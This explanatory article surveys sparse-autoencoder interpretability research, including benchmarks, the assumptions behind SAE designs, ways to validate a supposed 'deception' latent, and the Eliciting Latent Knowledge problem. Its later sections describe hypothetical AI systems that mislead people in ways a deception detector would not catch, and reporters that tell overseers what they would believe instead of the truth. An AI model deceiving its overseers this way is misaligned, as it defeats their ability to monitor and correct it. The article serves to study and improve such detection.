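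They also studied 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model in the same family, using the first letters of tokens as human concepts. Letters are a convenient test because nobody disputes whether a token begins with b. For each letter, they chose the latent that responded to the fewest tokens while still covering at least 70% of those beginning with that letter. The latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter. In 55%, the latent covered almost all the right tokens, but the set of tokens it responded to was typically 2.7 times too large. The latent for b also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so its concept was closer to "b near the start".

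This mismatch did not show up in the usual tests. A written rule for the b latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The held-out samples contained equal numbers of tokens from each group, so accepting too many tokens lowered the rule's score only slightly.

Zhang and colleagues looked for concepts that no single latent represents. They took 120 pairs of latents that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance, and asked a language model to describe the tokens that activated both. The description fitted well for 37 pairs, with an F1 above 0.7. Fourteen of these descriptions gave the obvious overlap of the two latents, such as words about antiquity when one latent represented ancient names and the other outdated things. Sixteen captured only part of what the latents shared.

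The other seven were new in the sense that the language model had found nothing in common between the two latents. In one pair, one latent responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs for sorting. Together they picked out verbs for adding, inserting, removing and deleting, with an F1 of 0.94. People already have words for all of these, but nobody would have found this concept by reading the two descriptions.

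Six pairs had no pattern that the language model could describe, even when the latents were active together 18 times as often as chance. These overlaps could be machine concepts, or Gemma might not use them either. The experiment can't show which, because it measured which tokens activate the latents, not whether Gemma uses the combination. The language model's judgement was also unreliable, since its descriptions were no more likely to fit new tokens when it judged that an overlap captured what two latents shared.

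We can't rely on an automatic description, even a good one, to locate the concept it describes. Zhang and colleagues took the 37 well-described overlaps, gathered the tokens that fitted each description, and looked for the latent that best covered them. In 24 cases, that was a third, much larger latent. For example, a description about farming led to a latent for everyday German, French, Spanish and Portuguese nouns.

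### What the tools assume

A method that finds units without labels still relies on assumptions about what a concept looks like. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies these assumptions for several SAE designs. The basic design and JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each latent, assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK SAEs assume that concepts lie at different angles from the origin and that each needs the same number of dimensions.

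If three concepts lie along one line from the origin, at distances of 1, 2 and 3, a latent with a flat boundary can isolate the nearest or the farthest but not the middle one. Sorting by angle doesn't separate them either, because all three lie at the same angle. In a similar experiment with artificial clusters, latents from the first two designs reached an F1 of 1 for an easily separated concept but no more than about 0.5 for one that a flat boundary couldn't isolate.

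In another experiment, five concepts occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every input, and it reconstructed each concept well only if that number exceeded the concept's dimensions. With eight active latents, it reconstructed only the six-dimensional concept well. So a missing latent can mean either that the model lacks the concept or that the concept has the wrong shape for the SAE.

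Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE called SpaDE, in which each latent has a location and responds to inputs near it. It did better in both experiments. On an image model's activations, some of its latents matched a whole class of photographs perfectly, such as French horns or petrol pumps. But SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by straight-line distance, and it split one artificial cluster into two. The researchers present it as an example of fitting the tool to the data, not as the best design for every case.

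*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a similar choice between treating concepts as directions and treating them as points. An SAE can capture the circle of months with latents that span the circle's plane, or with latents that mark points around it. The first description suggests a continuous scale and the second a set of separate kinds, although the activations are the same. People who disagree about whether a model has kinds can therefore be disagreeing about which tool to use.

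Two-dimensional plots can show clusters that aren't in the data. The popular method t-SNE arranges points on a page so that near neighbours in the original space stay close together, and the user sets roughly how many neighbours count. In 2016, Martin Wattenberg and two colleagues applied it to random points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. With a very low setting, the plot showed clumps, though the data had none. The sizes of clusters in such plots and the gaps between them may also mean nothing. We should treat clumps as categories only if they reappear at other settings and in the original space, and if the same procedure doesn't produce them from shuffled data.

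### Do sparse autoencoders help to find known concepts?

If SAE latents correspond to a model's concepts, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they chose up to 128 latents that differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations.

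The SAE probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. The researchers had expected an advantage when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, because a probe that uses a short list of meaningful latents should be less likely to overfit, but on average they found none. When the SAE probes could use every token in a passage instead of only the last, they beat the ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use every token too.

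In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on detecting a concept and on steering a model, which means changing its activations so that its answers include the concept. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE latents for Gemma 2. One language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, and another rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and use of the concept. The table shows results averaged over two layers in each of two models.

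| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

In detection with SAEs, choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of its description raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, nearly as high as the probe's. For most concepts, then, the SAE had a latent that worked, but choosing by description gave the wrong one. This counts more against automatic explanations than against the latents. The score for word counts is also a reason for caution, because it shows how well a method can do on these examples without looking inside the model.

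The probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose that a concept has strength s, an unrelated signal has strength n, and the activations are (s + n, n). The best probe recovers s exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the concept gets stronger, the activations move along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction also lowers the second number, which a change in the concept never does. Subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average with it gives the direction (1, 0), provided n has the same average in both groups. So poor steering with a probe doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the concept.

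In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebutted the steering results. They labelled latents by comparing their activity with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept only latents that seemed likely to affect the output. With these labels, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a common method for retraining a model with little compute, but not as well as prompting. Because they selected promising latents in advance, the result doesn't show that a typical latent steers well, but it does support the view that poor labels were part of the problem.

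Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Position*, that these comparisons test SAEs on a task for which good tools already exist. Someone who can name a concept can label examples and train a probe. An SAE is more useful for finding out which concepts matter, such as which properties of a headline make people click on it. In work they cite, SAE latents yielded more statistically significant answers to such questions than other methods did.

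Peng and colleagues' other main example comes from a language model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and before the model began the second line, researchers at Anthropic found an active latent for "rabbit", the word that would end that line. Further interventions confirmed that the model was planning ahead. It would have been hard to think of training a probe for "rabbit" at that point. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have specified it in advance, even if people already have a word for it.

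This division of labour seems sensible. Researchers can check a discovered concept afterwards with ordinary labels, so an unreliable latent does less harm when it is used to suggest concepts than when it is used to detect them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some people consider known concepts the more important problem. Safety auditors also need to know that their search hasn't missed anything dangerous. A single SAE misses many features, so a search that finds nothing alarming is weak evidence that the model contains nothing alarming.

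### Checking the claim that a unit represents deception

Suppose an SAE has a latent whose 20 strongest examples all come from passages where somebody lies. A language model labels it "deception", and a company wants to use it as an alarm. The examples are also consistent with a latent that responds to words such as "lie" and "secret", to crime fiction, to false statements whether or not the speaker knows they are false, or to other people's deception but not the model's own.

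Weak activations are the easiest to check. Researchers should sample passages from the latent's whole range of activity, including some where it is inactive, and ask people who don't know the activations to label them. If deception appears only among the strongest examples, the description covers a small part of what the latent does. The latent could still be useful with a threshold, but the claim would then apply only to strong activations.

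The sample should also contain deception about as often as real use does. Suppose the latent is active for 95% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it classifies 95% of answers correctly. But if only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 answers it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged answers are deceptive.

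New data can reveal that a latent depends on something incidental. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When they translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. Another latent seemed to distinguish text written by AI from text written by people, with an AUC of 0.82, but it mostly responded to punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop.

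The most useful new examples for testing a deception latent change one thing at a time. The same false sentence can come from a liar, someone who is mistaken or an actor on stage. Other examples can mislead using only true statements. The tests should also include the model's own answers in situations where it has a reason to mislead, because passages about liars can't show what the latent does when the model itself is lying.

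A random network is a useful control, since latents from untrained models can also get explanations that score well. Researchers can repeat the whole search, including picking the best latent, on a copy of the model with random weights. If the best latent in that copy detects deception equally well, the original result probably reflects the words in the test. A classifier based on word counts is a version of the same control that takes less compute.

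Many latents don't recur across sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds, so researchers should train several and compare each latent with its closest match in the others. They should check whether the same inputs activate both latents and measure the angle between their directions. A latent that appears in only one SAE may still reflect something in the model, but it doesn't justify a claim as strong as "the model has a deception feature."

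Intervention is the only one of these checks that tests whether the model uses the latent. In the method that Jørgensen and Hansen use, researchers set latent i to a chosen value α and leave everything else as it was, including the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. This changes the activations from x to

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ,

where fᵢ is the latent's original activity and dᵢ is its output direction. Setting α to 0 removes the latent's contribution.

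If the latent represents the model's own deception, removing it should reduce deceptive answers without making the model worse at unrelated tasks. Changing another latent by the same amount shouldn't have this effect. If raising the latent only makes the model write about spies and betrayal, it represents a topic. Large changes are hard to interpret, because stronger steering consistently made answers less relevant in *AxBench*. A lack of effect isn't conclusive either, since other units may carry the same information.

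The inputs that activate a latent and the outputs it causes are separate evidence, and "represents deception" usually implies both. Successful steering is evidence only about the outputs, so Jørgensen and Hansen go a little too far in suggesting that it would confirm a latent's true label. In the tiger example, raising N₄ might make a model write about tigers, although half of what activates the unit is cars. A latent that passes only some of the checks can still be described accurately, for example as "responds to English fiction about liars".

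### Eliciting latent knowledge

All of these checks rely on people being able to say which examples are deceptive. To study what happens when people can't tell, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault in their 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

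Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds out what the predictor has computed about the diamond and reports it. A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. They disagree only if something fools the person:

| Situation | Diamond is there | Viewer's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
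| Quiet night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible theft | No | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a fake image | No | Yes | No | Yes |

People would label the third case wrongly, so including it in training would reward the human simulator. Researchers can stage some thefts and label those correctly, but this covers only the tricks they can think of.

Ontology mismatch makes the problem harder. If the predictor had a unit for "the diamond is in the vault", a reporter could read it directly. But the predictor might represent the scene in terms of atoms, or of quantities nobody has named, with no single part corresponding to the diamond. The direct translator would then have to do a complicated conversion, while the human simulator could use whatever the predictor had learned about people.

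The forum post *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that a model trained to predict human text has more reason to learn what people will call a tree than what is actually a tree. The first concept includes any fake good enough to fool people, so it differs from the concept people are trying to get at when they study biology. Asking the model in plain language for "actual" trees doesn't solve the problem, because the words still have to connect to the right concept inside the model.

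The post's analogy for this is a person who has to say what is going on in a room from a simulation of every molecule in it. The person understands the question but still has to find the objects in the simulation. According to the post, "actually a tree" may also not be a well-defined concept, and people might never settle on one answer even if they studied trees forever.

The theory of natural latents suggests that some abstractions may be useful to any good predictor, in which case the translation between a model's concepts and human ones could be fairly simple. The post takes this possibility seriously but expects a model's categories to diverge further from human ones as it becomes more capable, which is a conjecture about future systems. A commenter suggests that ordinary human concepts may be good enough for a system that is honest and doesn't pursue its goals too hard. The author finds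 this plausible and is mainly worried about extremely capable systems, which could exploit every gap between what looks good to people and what is good.

The supposed deception latent may therefore track what people would call deceptive. It could then pass every check and still stay inactive when the model misleads people in a way they wouldn't recognise.

### Training a model to use human categories

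One response is to avoid the mismatch by training models to use categories that people already understand. Concept bottlenecks do this directly, and AligNet does it more loosely by training vision models to match human similarity judgements. This helps when people have to check or correct a decision, because a doctor can dispute a model's finding of a bone spur but not the value of an unnamed latent.

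The main objection to a fixed ontology is that it may fit the world badly. Biologists classified fungi as plants until well into the twentieth century, although fungi are more closely related to animals. A network that had to use the categories of 1950 would have grouped mushrooms with oaks. It would then have made worse predictions about mushrooms or encoded the missing information in its scores, as in the bottleneck whose scores revealed which organisms are kept at home. Such leaks are therefore most likely where the categories fit worst, which is also where people most need to know what the model is doing.

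A compromise is to take the categories from the model and their names from existing words. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains an SAE on CLIP, a model that connects images with text. It names each latent with the closest word from a large vocabulary, then builds a concept bottleneck from the named latents. Researchers don't have to guess beforehand which concepts will be useful, but a latent that matches none of the words well gets a misleading label.

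Other researchers constrain the form of a model's computation instead of its categories. In 2025, a team at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each unit had few connections. Their calculations were much easier to follow, but the models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

Critics argue that any such constraint is still a guess about how the world divides up, and that a wrong guess produces a mess that reveals little about the right division. Defenders reply that sparsity, though a crude guess, has already produced units that are easier to understand, so researchers can improve on it step by step. A constraint's effect on performance gives some indication of who is right in a particular case. A constraint that fits the problem should do little harm and may even help, as it did when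 AligNet's vision models improved on other tasks. A large drop in performance suggests a poor fit, though it can also come from inefficient training.

Fixed categories seem most promising for narrow tasks with well-tested concepts, such as grading X-rays. Even there, it would be safer to give the model some unlabelled units and measure how much its grades depend on them than to assume that the doctors' list of concepts is complete. If the unlabelled units decide many of the grades, the list is missing something, and researchers can look for it in those units.
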